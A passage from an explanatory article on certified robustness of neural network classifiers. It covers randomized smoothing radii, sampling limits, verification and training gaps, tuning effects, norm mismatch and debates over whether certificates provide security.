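| Small vision transformers for CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Residual networks for CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
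| VGG-16 for ImageNet | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a problem is. Some of the VGG-16 problems let the adversary change only a single pixel, which leaves most of the network's neurons stable. The vision transformers are tiny, but their attention layers multiply values together, which is harder to bound than a ReLU. Their designers had to cut them to two or three layers and limit the perturbation to 1/255. The collision-avoidance networks have just 300 neurons, but early verifiers needed days to check some of their properties. In 2025 the time limit for each property was under two minutes.

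The competition's results can't be read as certified accuracies either. For the CIFAR-100 networks, the benchmark's organisers removed every image that plain CROWN could certify, to keep the problems challenging. Verifiers had 100 seconds for each remaining image.

Verifiers can also contain mistakes. Under the strictest rules in 2025, the judges recorded five incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT and two for CORA, another entrant. SobolBox, which relies on sampling and does not produce sound proofs, had 55. Some disagreements came from rounding, which could make the same counterexample violate a property on one machine but not on another. One benchmark now consists entirely of networks with hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss, so a verifier that claims a proof on one of them probably has a bug. In the longer term, Kaulen and colleagues want verifiers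 to produce independently checkable proofs.

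## Why can a randomized smoothing certificate be tight and still understate robustness?

Randomized smoothing does not trace bounds through a network, so it avoids the looseness that usually builds up with each layer. It adds random noise to an input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. The more one-sided the vote, the larger the perturbation that provably cannot change the result. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a radius can be guaranteed from a given vote. They used this to certify full-resolution ImageNet classifiers, which no other certified defence could handle at the time.

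The guarantee applies to the majority vote over noisy copies of the input, not to the original network, so a user who wants it must run the network many times for each prediction.

### From a vote share to a radius

The original network f is called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g gives an input x the label that f most often gives to x plus Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Let p be the share of noisy copies that get the most common label, A. An adversary who adds a perturbation δ to x shifts every noisy copy by δ. The smoothed classifier still predicts A if f gives that label to more than half of the shifted copies.

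If we know nothing about f except p, we have to assume the worst base classifier that fits. Its region for label A holds a share p of the original cloud and as little as possible of the moved one. At a point z, the two clouds' densities have the ratio

density after the move / density before = exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²))

The ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ, and it rises with that distance. The worst region therefore contains every point up to some distance in that direction and none beyond it, so it is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. Any other region with the same p has points with a higher ratio in place of some of these, so it keeps more of the moved cloud. This argument is known as the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

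Along the direction of δ the cloud follows a bell curve, so a half-space that holds a share p of it has its boundary at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The perturbation brings the centre of the cloud closer to that boundary by ‖δ‖, which gives

share of the moved cloud with label A ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This is more than one half whenever ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), so

certified L2 radius = σΦ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. The input dimension doesn't appear in the formula. Raising σ doesn't increase the radius indefinitely, because stronger noise hides more of the image and p falls. Covering the usual L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 requires an L2 radius of 1.74, which at σ = 0.5 means p must be above 0.9997.

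Ford and colleagues used the same expression to estimate the distance to an ordinary network's nearest error, but their estimate relied on the boundary being flat. For the smoothed classifier, the expression is a valid lower bound whatever the shape of the base classifier's regions.

### Tight for the vote share, loose for the network

Cohen and colleagues also proved that p alone cannot certify a larger radius. For any perturbation longer than σΦ⁻¹(p), there is a half-space classifier that has exactly the observed vote share p and changes its prediction under that perturbation. If the base classifier is linear, smoothing does not change its predictions, and the certified radius equals the true distance to the decision boundary.

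A trained network is nonlinear, so its vote share may come from a region shaped very differently from a half-space. The table compares three base classifiers that all have p = 0.99 at σ = 0.1 in 3,072 dimensions. The first assigns class A to a half-space, the second to a slab centred on the input, and the third to a ball centred on the input.

| Region with label A | Certified radius | True distance at which the vote changes |
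|---|---|---|
| Half-space | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Slab | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Ball | 0.23 | 1.36 |

The ball has a radius of about 5.7. Moving the input's noisy copies by 0.23 hardly changes their distances from the ball's centre, because almost all of the noise is perpendicular to the move. The certified radius is therefore too small by a factor of nearly six, and a more precise value of p would not correct this.

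In randomized smoothing, all the noisy copies of an input move together, so a half-space is the worst shape of error set for robustness, although it was the best shape in the isoperimetric inequality, where each point can move in its own direction.

The formula is also conservative because it treats all the other labels as a single label. If the runner-up, the label with the second most votes, has a vote share of q, the full version of the theorem gives a radius of (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). For p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, this is 0.77σ, three times the 0.25σ from the simple formula. For p = 0.4 and q = 0.1, the simple formula gives no certificate, but the full version gives a radius of 0.51σ.

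### What sampling costs

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues ran the base classifier on 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label, then on 100,000 new copies to estimate its share. They replaced the observed share with a lower confidence limit, which exceeds the true p with probability at most 0.1%. If the limit is one half or less, the procedure abstains.

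This caution reduces the radius more when there are fewer votes. Suppose σ = 0.5 and 99% of the votes agree. With 100,000 votes, the radius falls only from 1.163 to 1.145, but with 200 votes it falls to 0.80.

Even a unanimous vote doesn't prove that p is 1. If all n votes agree and the permitted error rate is α, the confidence limit is α^(1/n), so no certificate can exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). For an error rate of 0.001, the caps are:

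| Unanimous votes | Largest possible certified radius |
|---|---|
| 200 | 1.8σ |
| 10,000 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 3.8σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.3σ |

The number of votes caps the radius that randomized smoothing can certify. The cap applies even to a classifier that gives every input the same label, although no perturbation can change its output. With 100,000 votes at σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at a radius of 1 is zero for every network. Raising the cap to 5σ would take about 24 million votes.

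*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* uses only 200 votes per input because each vote requires running a language model with 8 billion parameters. For one model and dataset, the median certified radius was 0.456 at σ = 0.25, 0.913 at σ = 0.5 and 1.826 at σ = 1. These are the largest radii that 200 votes can certify at those noise levels, so at least half of the certified inputs had unanimous votes. The medians therefore reflect the sample size rather than the model's robustness.

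The runner-up formula needs confidence limits on several vote shares at once. The standard correction divides the error rate by the number of classes, which leaves one in a million for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) merges the rare labels into a single group, which typically leaves three to five groups to correct for and keeps the guarantee valid. It also gives a counterexample to earlier work that divided the error rate by only two. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also warns against approximate confidence intervals, because they can make the radius too long when there are few samples or the vote shares are extreme. Delattre and colleagues conclude that better intervals do not fully explain the gap between certified and observed robustness.

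Sampling also weakens the guarantee in practice. The certificate ensures that no perturbation within the certified radius changes the winner of the full vote, but a system can only estimate that vote from a limited number of samples. An adversary who stays just inside the radius may be able to bring the vote close to a tie, and the system will then often abstain.

### Measured slack

Cullen, Liu and colleagues attacked smoothed classifiers on three image datasets and compared the certified radius with the distance to the nearest adversarial example they found (*Et Tu Certifications*, 2024).

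| Images | σ | Inputs with an adversarial example found | Its distance beyond the certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 91% | 56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 96% | 56% |
| MNIST | 0.5 | 90% | 82% |
| MNIST | 1.0 | 97% | 90% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 63% | 127% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 52% | 157% |

On CIFAR-10, the nearest adversarial examples found were about 1.6 times as far away as the certified radius, and on ImageNet 2.3 to 2.6 times. Some of this gap comes from the search, which may miss closer examples. A standard gradient attack found CIFAR-10 examples 72% and 77% beyond the certified radius, compared with 56% for the search used here, and a better search might narrow the gap further. An example also counted only if the vote for the wrong label was clear enough to certify, which places it slightly past the decision boundary.

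The last column can also be biased in the opposite direction, because it leaves out inputs for which the search found nothing, and their true distances may be many times the certified ones. On ImageNet at σ = 1, almost half of the inputs were left out, so the 157% describes only the rest, which were easier to fool.

Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, found a larger gap in a regression task. Their network estimates the angle of a rotated handwritten digit, and the smoothed prediction is the average estimate over noisy copies of the image. The certificate gives a radius within which this prediction moves by no more than 10°. For each of 100 digits, they searched for the smallest perturbation that moved the prediction by more than 10°. The search succeeded on 82 digits, and the perturbations it found averaged 3.4 times the certified radius (median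 3.5).

For the other 18 digits, the search found no violation up to its limit of 5.0, more than 30 times the average certified radius, so including them would raise the average ratio. On two of the 82 digits, the search found a violation inside the certified radius, in one case at 39% of that radius, so those two certificates were false. The method estimates averages and gradients from samples and uses approximate confidence intervals, and a few failures are expected at the 95% confidence level used here.

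### Using more than the vote share

A certificate can exceed the tight radius only if it uses information other than p. In regression, the simplest example, suppose a function's outputs under noise have variance C and a user tolerates a change of τ in the smoothed prediction. Zhang and Frank derive a radius of σ√ln(1 + τ²/C) from the variance alone. For a linear function with slope G, the variance is σ²G² and the true radius is τ/G. If τ = 3σG, the true radius is 3σ, but the formula gives only 1.52σ.

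They then add the slope G of the smoothed function at the input. The largest possible change at distance R becomes

√(C − σ²G²) × √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²) + RG

For a linear function the first term is zero, and the certificate is exact. In the digit task, using the slope as well as the mean, variance and range of the outputs raised the average certified radius from 0.090 to 0.210, with each method at its best noise level. In a test of estimating people's ages from photographs, the average radius rose from 1.65 to 2.15.

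For classification, Delattre and colleagues certify a larger radius by using a limit on how fast the base classifier's scores can change. The worst-case half-space classifier's score drops from 1 to 0 at its boundary, while a network whose score has a Lipschitz constant of 4 needs a distance of at least 0.25 for the same drop. At σ = 0.12 and an average score of 0.76, assuming the worst case within that Lipschitz limit gives a radius of 0.100, compared with 0.085 when the score can drop suddenly.

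Proving the Lipschitz constant is difficult. For one noise-trained network with 110 layers, a gradient search near the inputs suggested a local constant of about 19, while multiplying the layers' constants gave nearly ten billion. Radii based on such a search are estimates, like the CLEVER score, and not certificates. On CIFAR-10, these estimated radii gave accuracies closer to the accuracy under attack than the standard radii did. The remaining gap is probably smaller than it appears, because the attack was not aimed directly at the smoothed classifier and a better-aimed attack would lower the accuracy.

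A neighbouring input's certificate can also increase an input's certified radius. Suppose an input has a certified radius of 1.0 and a neighbour 0.3 away has a radius of 1.5. The neighbour's certificate covers every point within 1.2 of the input, so the input's radius rises to 1.2. *Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2022) uses gradients to search for such neighbours. It reports larger radii for over 80% of inputs in Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, but the average gain was about 5%.

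A single neighbour probably adds little. Cohen and colleagues cite a result that σΦ⁻¹(p) can change by no more than the distance between two inputs. With exact vote shares, a neighbour 0.3 away from an input with a radius of 1.0 could therefore have a radius of at most 1.3, and its ball would add nothing to the radius certified around the original input. A gain like the one from 1.0 to 1.2 can only recover radius lost to the confidence limit, which more votes at the original input would also recover. Each extra neighbour also adds a chance that a lucky sample will produce too large a radius, so the permitted error rate has to cover all of them.

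Several certified balls together can guarantee a larger radius around a point than any one of them alone. Suppose two inputs lie on opposite sides of a point, each at a distance of 1 from it and each with a certified radius of 1.5. Their combined balls contain a ball of radius 1.12 around the point, even if its own certificate reaches only 1.0. Cullen and colleagues use up to three balls and also exclude points outside the pixel cube. They judge further balls impractical because the number needed to cover every remaining direction grows exponentially with the dimension.

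Knowing which changes a classifier ignores can also enlarge the certified region. In *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022) studied classifiers of point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points in space. If shifting or rotating the whole object never changes the base classifier's output, it never changes the smoothed classifier's output either. The prediction therefore also stays the same for any perturbed object that a shift or rotation can bring back inside the certified ball. For example, moving each of 100 points by 0.1 in the same direction gives a perturbation of length 1, but undoing the shift reduces that length to zero.

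For shifts, this simple rule is the best certificate that p and the invariance allow, but it doesn't lengthen the certified radius because it doesn't help with perturbations that contain no overall shift. For rotations, Schuchardt and Günnemann derived a stronger certificate by finding the worst classifier that ignores rotation. With σ = 0.5, a vote share of 0.8 and a very small object, it covered an enlargement of length 0.73, compared with about 0.4 for the standard certificate.

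That advantage fades when the object is large compared with the noise, as it was in the tests on real data. When perturbed objects were rotated by up to 10°, the standard certificate covered almost none of those rotated more than 2°, while both invariance-aware certificates were almost unaffected. With its guaranteed lower limits, the stronger certificate covered no object that the simple rule missed.

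### Why average certified radius misleads

Many papers on smoothing summarise a classifier by its average certified radius, counting misclassified inputs as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) proves that a classifier that always gives the same label can have an average as large as you like. Its votes are unanimous, so its radius on inputs of that class grows without limit as the number of votes rises.

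They compare this constant classifier with one that has a correct vote share of 0.9 on every input, for two equally common classes and σ = 1. With 50 votes per input, the constant classifier has the higher average certified radius, 0.565 against 0.544. Its average is slightly lower with 100 votes, at 0.750 against 0.756, but higher again with 200, at 0.913 against 0.909. It remains higher for any larger number of votes, even though the constant classifier is wrong on half the inputs and the other classifier is right on all of them.

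The cause is the shape of Φ⁻¹, which rises steeply as p approaches 1. With 100,000 votes, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ. On a hard input, p would have to rise from zero to 0.76 to add the same 0.7σ. Increases that leave p below one half add nothing to the radius.

Sun and colleagues found this bias in trained CIFAR-10 networks. All the specialised training methods they examined left more inputs with a very low share of correct votes than plain training on noisy images did. To test whether favouring easy inputs was enough to raise the average, they designed a method that does so deliberately. It discards hard training images, shows the network easy ones more often and searches for noise that still makes the network misclassify the easy ones. The table compares this method with plain noise training at σ = 1.

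| Training | Average certified radius | Certified accuracy at radius 0 | At 0.5 | At 1 | At 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | 0.534 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 6.0% |
| Favouring easy images | 0.844 | 42.0% | 36.5% | 31.1% | 20.6% |

The average rose by 58%, the highest of the seven methods compared, while accuracy on unperturbed images fell by 9.5 percentage points. A user who faces large perturbations may want the gains at large radii. But a face-recognition system with a high average could still fail consistently on certain faces.

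Of ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that customised a network and claimed the best results in smoothing, seven based the claim only on the average certified radius and did not improve certified accuracy at every radius. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting certified accuracy at several radii, using the best noise level for each. When the number of votes differs between studies, they suggest publishing the distribution of the vote share p instead. If one network has more inputs than another above each vote-share threshold from 0.5 to 1, it is better regardless of how many votes the evaluator uses.

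## How far is certified accuracy below accuracy under attack?

On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, the best networks keep more than 70% accuracy under attack, while the highest certified accuracy is about 40%. These figures describe different networks, so the difference doesn't mean that certificates are 30 percentage points too low. It combines a verification gap and a training gap. The verification gap is the difference between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy for the same network. The training gap is the accuracy under attack that developers lose by training a network to be certifiable instead of only to resist attacks.

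### How much of the gap comes from weak attacks

Tjeng and colleagues' exact results for digit classifiers showed that part of the verification gap can come from the attack missing adversarial examples. The table combines the two results given earlier with their results at budgets of 0.2 and 0.3. All four networks have the same design but were trained with different L∞ budgets.

| L∞ budget | Best earlier certificate | Exact robust accuracy | Accuracy under gradient attack | Share of the gap due to the attack |
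|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.18% | 95.62% | 95.89% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 82.50% | 89.32% | 90.46% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 64.97% | 74.21% | 77.30% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 37.51% | 51.02% | 60.78% | 42% |

The attack was most likely to fail on images whose distance to the decision boundary was close to the perturbation budget. For these images, only a small fraction of the allowed perturbations cross the boundary, so a search can easily miss them.

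On CIFAR-10, the verifier left only a few images undecided. For a network with a budget of 2/255, robust accuracy was between 49.80% and 50.16%, compared with 46.41% from the earlier certificate and 51.77% under attack. For a second network, with a budget of 8/255, it was between 22.40% and 22.71%, compared with 21.48% from the earlier certificate and 23.48% under attack. The second network's earlier certificate was only two points below its accuracy under attack, but its clean accuracy was just 27.07%.

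Attacks can do much worse on binarized networks, in which every neuron outputs 0 or 1 and every weight is 1, −1 or 0. Whether such a network is robust can be written as a logic formula, which a specialised solver can settle exactly and without rounding errors. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, did this for every test image without a timeout, so the difference between their attack results and their exact results is entirely the attack's error. For a small digit classifier with an L∞ budget of 0.3, accuracy under a gradient attack was 80.70% and robust accuracy was 66.42%.

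The attack works poorly because a neuron that jumps from 0 to 1 has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so both training and attack have to use the gradient of a smoother function instead. The choice of function matters. The table shows larger CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, each attacked with the same substitute used to train it.

| Substitute gradient | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Exact robust accuracy |
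|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off sharply | 35.42% | 22.79% | 11.13% |
| Smooth | 38.79% | 24.98% | 14.70% |
| Smooth, retuned each epoch to strengthen the attack | 35.17% | 24.69% | 20.08% |

In the first row, accuracy under attack is twice the true worst-case accuracy. The second network also scores slightly higher than the third under attack, although the third is more robust by over five points.

Ordinary networks can have this problem too. Jia and Rinard quote earlier results for a real-valued digit classifier of the same small design, also at a budget of 0.3. Its accuracy under attack was 92.05%. An exact verifier certified 80.68% of images and ran out of time on 1.02%, so robust accuracy was at most 81.70%. At least 10 of the 11 points in the verification gap therefore arose because the attack missed adversarial perturbations.

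Evaluators also weaken attacks to save computing time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tested networks on a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images with a reduced version of AutoAttack, and its accuracy figures were about 0.5 points higher than those on the public leaderboard.

### Verification gaps in recent networks

Recent networks trained for certification have much smaller verification gaps, even under stronger attacks. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) tested each network with both AutoAttack and α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2025 competition. They compared their own training method, AD-CERT, with their rerun of an earlier one, CC-DIST, using the same seven-layer design for every network.

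| Images | Norm and budget | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy | Verification gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L∞, 0.1 | AD-CERT | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% | 0.02 |
| MNIST | L∞, 0.3 | AD-CERT | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 2/255 | CC-DIST | 81.04% | 69.97% | 59.80% | 10.17 |
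| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | CC-DIST | 54.32% | 35.69% | 34.55% | 1.14 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | L∞, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% | 2.95 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | L∞, 1/255 | CC-DIST | 43.79% | 32.66% | 23.57% | 9.09 |

For the AD-CERT network at 8/255, robust accuracy must lie between the certified 35.84% and the 36.69% measured under attack, so each figure is within 0.85 points of the true value. The CC-DIST figures depend partly on tuning. The paper that introduced CC-DIST reported a certified accuracy of 64.60% at 2/255, nearly five points higher than in the rerun.

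The same verifier has had little success with networks trained only on attacked examples. At 2/255, one such network with the same seven layers was 72.41% accurate under AutoAttack, but α,β-CROWN could not certify any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each. Melis and colleagues record its certified accuracy as approximately zero. Ten images are too few to establish that, since a true rate of up to 26% would produce ten failures in a row at least 5% of the time. Even if the certified accuracy were 26%, the verification gap would be 46 points.

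A poor classifier can have a small verification gap. One that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" has a gap of zero, because its clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy are all 10%.

### What certifiable training costs

Adversarial training lowers the network's loss on the worst perturbation that an attack finds, which may be milder than the true worst case. Certified training lowers an upper bound on the worst-case loss, usually computed with interval bounds. This can restrict a network unnecessarily, as the earlier two-neuron example shows. That network is robust to every perturbation of size 1, but interval bounds overestimate its possible output by a factor of two and so cannot certify it. Training would have to shrink both output weights by more than a quarter before they could. Many such restrictions together leave a network less able to tell classes apart.

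Networks trained with tighter relaxations have consistently done worse than networks trained with plain intervals. Melis and colleagues cite one explanation, which is that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise. The leading methods instead combine the interval loss with an ordinary adversarial loss. One of them, SABR, computes intervals only for a small box around a perturbation found by an attack. The resulting loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss, but the certificates are still valid because a separate verifier computes them after training.

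AD-CERT takes its adversarial part from a teacher, a network of the same design trained on attacked examples. The new network, the student, is trained to give an attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one. If the teacher gives "cat" 70% and "dog" 20%, the ideal gap between the student's two scores is ln(0.7/0.2), or about 1.25. Ordinary adversarial training has no such target and rewards larger gaps without limit. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes training smoother.

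Because teacher and student share a design, comparing them gives a direct measure of the training gap.

| Images and L∞ budget | Clean accuracy, teacher | Clean accuracy, student | Under AutoAttack, teacher | Under AutoAttack, student | Training gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47% | 99.25% | 98.97% | 98.55% | 0.42 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% | 98.85% | 93.83% | 94.64% | −0.81 |
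| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 79.21% | 72.41% | 68.39% | 4.02 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 53.69% | 41.99% | 36.69% | 5.30 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 40.06% | 33.16% | 31.14% | 2.02 |

On the colour photographs, clean accuracy falls more than accuracy under attack. At 8/255, the student loses five points under attack but nearly 20 on unperturbed images.

The weight on the interval loss controls the trade-off between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. When Melis and colleagues lowered it on Tiny-ImageNet, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack both rose. Certified accuracy rose too at first, then fell sharply as the network became too hard to verify. A developer who tunes the weight for certified accuracy therefore stops lowering it before accuracy under attack peaks.

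*Certified defences hurt generalisation*, by De Bartolomeis and colleagues, reports that in experiments on computer vision tasks, certified defences had worse accuracy, robustness and fairness than defences tested only by attack. It suggests that this happens because training has to satisfy a large number of relaxed constraints, and because adversarial perturbations often point in the same direction as the signal, meaning the feature that distinguishes the classes.

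To see how the second cause could work, suppose a feature equals 0.45 in one class and 0.55 in the other, and the adversary can shift it by 0.04. The feature still separates the classes after the shift. But if a loose relaxation treats the shift as 0.06, the classes appear to overlap, and the network learns to ignore a feature it could safely have used.

But the training gap is not always positive, as the MNIST row at 0.3 shows. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) used certified training specifically to raise accuracy under attack. They started from adversarial training with a one-step attack, which can fail abruptly, leaving a network that resists that attack but has almost no accuracy under attacks with several steps. Adding an interval term to the loss prevented this failure. In some settings the result matched or beat training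 on a five-step attack, which takes much more computation.

De Palma and colleagues found that, with shallower networks and longer training, interval training alone beat training on a ten-step attack at large perturbation budgets on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on multi-step attacks also had smaller interval losses than networks trained on a one-step attack, so the two kinds of training have partly similar effects. These results are compatible with a positive training gap elsewhere, because they tuned the interval term for accuracy under attack, whereas most certified training is tuned for certificates.

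### How tuning affects the published figures

Most papers on certified training report only one trade-off between clean and certified accuracy for each method, which makes methods hard to compare. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) used three automated searches of 100 settings each to look for the best trade-offs each method could reach. The older methods turned out to be poorly tuned. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation size of 2/255, one of them gained nearly six points of clean accuracy over its best published result.

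At 8/255, every method they tested supplied some of the best compromises, including plain interval training, the oldest. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large budgets has stalled. The figures collected by Melis and colleagues fit this conclusion. Between plain interval training and AD-CERT, certified accuracy rose from 55.99% to 65.08% at 2/255 but only from 35.28% to 35.84% at 8/255. (The 65.08% is still below the 67.49% that Zhang and Sun calculated as a ceiling.)

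Published certified accuracies also somewhat overestimate certified accuracy on new images, because researchers commonly tune their settings on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 searches, tuning on a fifth of the training images instead, and every method did worse on the test set. The certificates for individual test images remain valid, but a network chosen because it does well on those images will usually do worse on others.

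Raising the time limit from 100 seconds per image to 1,000 left the best CIFAR-10 trade-offs unchanged, but increased the total verification time for one method at 2/255 from 208 hours to 1,311.

### The best attacked and certified networks

RobustBench, the public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, mainly ranks networks by accuracy under attack, although it also accepts certifiable ones. It invites submissions of better attacks, so a network's score can fall after publication. According to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, a network by Bartoldson and colleagues ranks first on CIFAR-10, and a 2023 network by Wang and colleagues ranks fifth. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists the 2023 network's score as 70.69% at an L∞ budget of 8/255, so the top network's score must be at least that high.

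The AD-CERT network has a certified accuracy of 35.84% at the same budget, almost 35 points lower. The results for its teacher make it possible to divide up that difference:

| Step | Accuracy | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' network, under AutoAttack | 70.69% | – |
| Seven-layer teacher, under AutoAttack | 41.99% | 28.70 |
| Seven-layer student, under AutoAttack | 36.69% | 5.30 |
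| Seven-layer student, certified | 35.84% | 0.85 |

Most of the difference is between a very large network and a small one, both trained to resist attacks. It therefore reflects network size, training data and training methods, and has little to do with the precision of certificates. Certification still contributes indirectly, because interval bounds tend to widen with each layer and researchers have mostly kept certifiable networks shallow.

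SortNet, whose architecture limits how fast its outputs can change with the input, does better at this budget, with a certified accuracy of 40.39% and a clean accuracy of 54.84%. At 2/255, however, its certified accuracy is only 56.94%, eight points below AD-CERT's.

Limiting each layer's Lipschitz constant may also make larger certifiable networks possible. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built networks with one to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier networks of this type had at most 32 million. Their layers use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the data without changing any L2 distance. The layers described earlier, which each widened intervals by √2, were also orthogonal, but any number of them combined have an L2 Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, which is also the product of their individual constants.

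Convolutions, the usual way of combining neighbouring pixels, don't fit easily into this scheme. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image, possibly reversing its sign. They therefore replace convolutions with shifts of some channels and use the orthogonal matrices for mixing. On ImageNet, their certified accuracy at an L2 budget of 1 is up to 8% higher than that of earlier Lipschitz networks, and performance was still improving at the largest sizes they tried. These results are for L2, so they are weak evidence about the 35-point difference under L∞.

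### Why results in different norms cannot be subtracted

*LiST* (2026), a paper on training Lipschitz networks, places robust accuracy between the certified and attacked figures, which works only if both use the same norm and budget. To convert an L2 radius into a guaranteed L∞ radius for CIFAR-10's 3,072 values, we have to divide by √3072, or about 55:

| Certificate on CIFAR-10 | What it guarantees in the other norm |
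|---|---|
| L2 radius 0.5 | L∞ radius 2.3/255 |
| L2 radius 1 | L∞ radius 4.6/255 |
| L2 radius 1.74 | L∞ radius 8/255 |
| L∞ radius 8/255 | L2 radius 0.031 |

No conversion that uses only the radius can do better. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the general rule for any pair of these norms and warn that a mismatch can create a false sense of security.

An L2 budget of 0.5 and an L∞ budget of 8/255 each allow changes that the other forbids. The first allows a single value to change by 0.5, and the second allows all 3,072 values to change by 8/255. Certified accuracy in one norm can therefore be higher than accuracy under attack in the other, and the difference between them doesn't measure how loose the certificate is.

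Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, plot certified L2 accuracy alongside accuracy under L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They attribute the widening gap at large budgets to what they call norm mismatch, but they take the gap at small budgets as proof that certificates are pessimistic. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the mismatch exists at every budget.

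Dhar and colleagues show that each block of their network at most doubles the distance between two inputs, then state that the same limit holds for a stack of these blocks. In general, two such blocks in a row can multiply a distance by four, so the certified radii are too large unless some other property of the network prevents this.

### Does a certificate make a classifier secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. A certificate guarantees that nearby inputs get the same label, but not that the label is right. Under randomized smoothing, a classifier that gives one fixed label to 75% of the noisy copies of every input would have a certified radius of 0.67σ at every input, but it would be wrong on every image from another class.

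Manipulated inputs can have certificates too. Suppose an adversary moves an image by an L2 distance of 1 into the wrong decision region, to a point where the certified radius is 0.4. The system receives only the altered image, so it reports a wrong label with a valid certificate. Researchers who measure certified accuracy avoid this problem because they know the correct labels and start from unaltered images. A deployed system has no correct labels to check against, and its inputs may already be altered.

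The certificate is still informative if the size of the adversary's change is limited. If no adversary could have moved the image by more than 0.3, a certified radius of 0.4 would show that the classifier gives the original image the same label. The attack then cannot have changed the prediction, although the prediction may still be wrong. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against an adversary with a known limit. They doubt that real adversaries stay within one, since rotating or shifting an image can produce a large change in every norm without looking suspicious. These certificates also do not cover other threats, such as tampering with the training data.

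They also warn that publishing certificates can help an adversary, who can skip the certified region and search just beyond it, so they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. Most broadly, they worry that the word "guarantee" will lead organisations to neglect other protections, which they call "security theater".

Rounding errors can make a certificate wrong even for perturbations within its stated budget. Jia and Rinard cite work that exploited these errors to construct adversarial examples for networks that an exact verifier had certified as robust.

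The best reply to these criticisms is that a sound certificate also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Hu and colleagues make this argument for certified training, noting that networks that look robust today may fail against more sophisticated attacks. Cullen and colleagues themselves describe uncertified defences as a game of cat and mouse, in which each defence lasts until someone finds an attack it doesn't cover. They acknowledge that a partial guarantee can improve security, but think the risk of misunderstanding outweighs this benefit when certificates are presented as proof of safety. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the budget describes the threat and whether users understand its limits.

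Where the budget does describe the threat, the choice between the two kinds of training depends on how much attacks might still improve. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the seven-layer teacher is 41.99% accurate under AutoAttack, and the student's certified accuracy is 35.84%. A new attack would have to fool the teacher on more than another 6% of images before the student was certain to be more robust. The gradient attack on the small binarized digit classifier overestimated robust accuracy by 14 points, so a 6-point error is possible. But AutoAttack is a stronger test, and the larger ensemble of Scionis and colleagues did no better on average under L∞. The teacher is also 20 points more accurate on unperturbed images, and new attacks would not change that.
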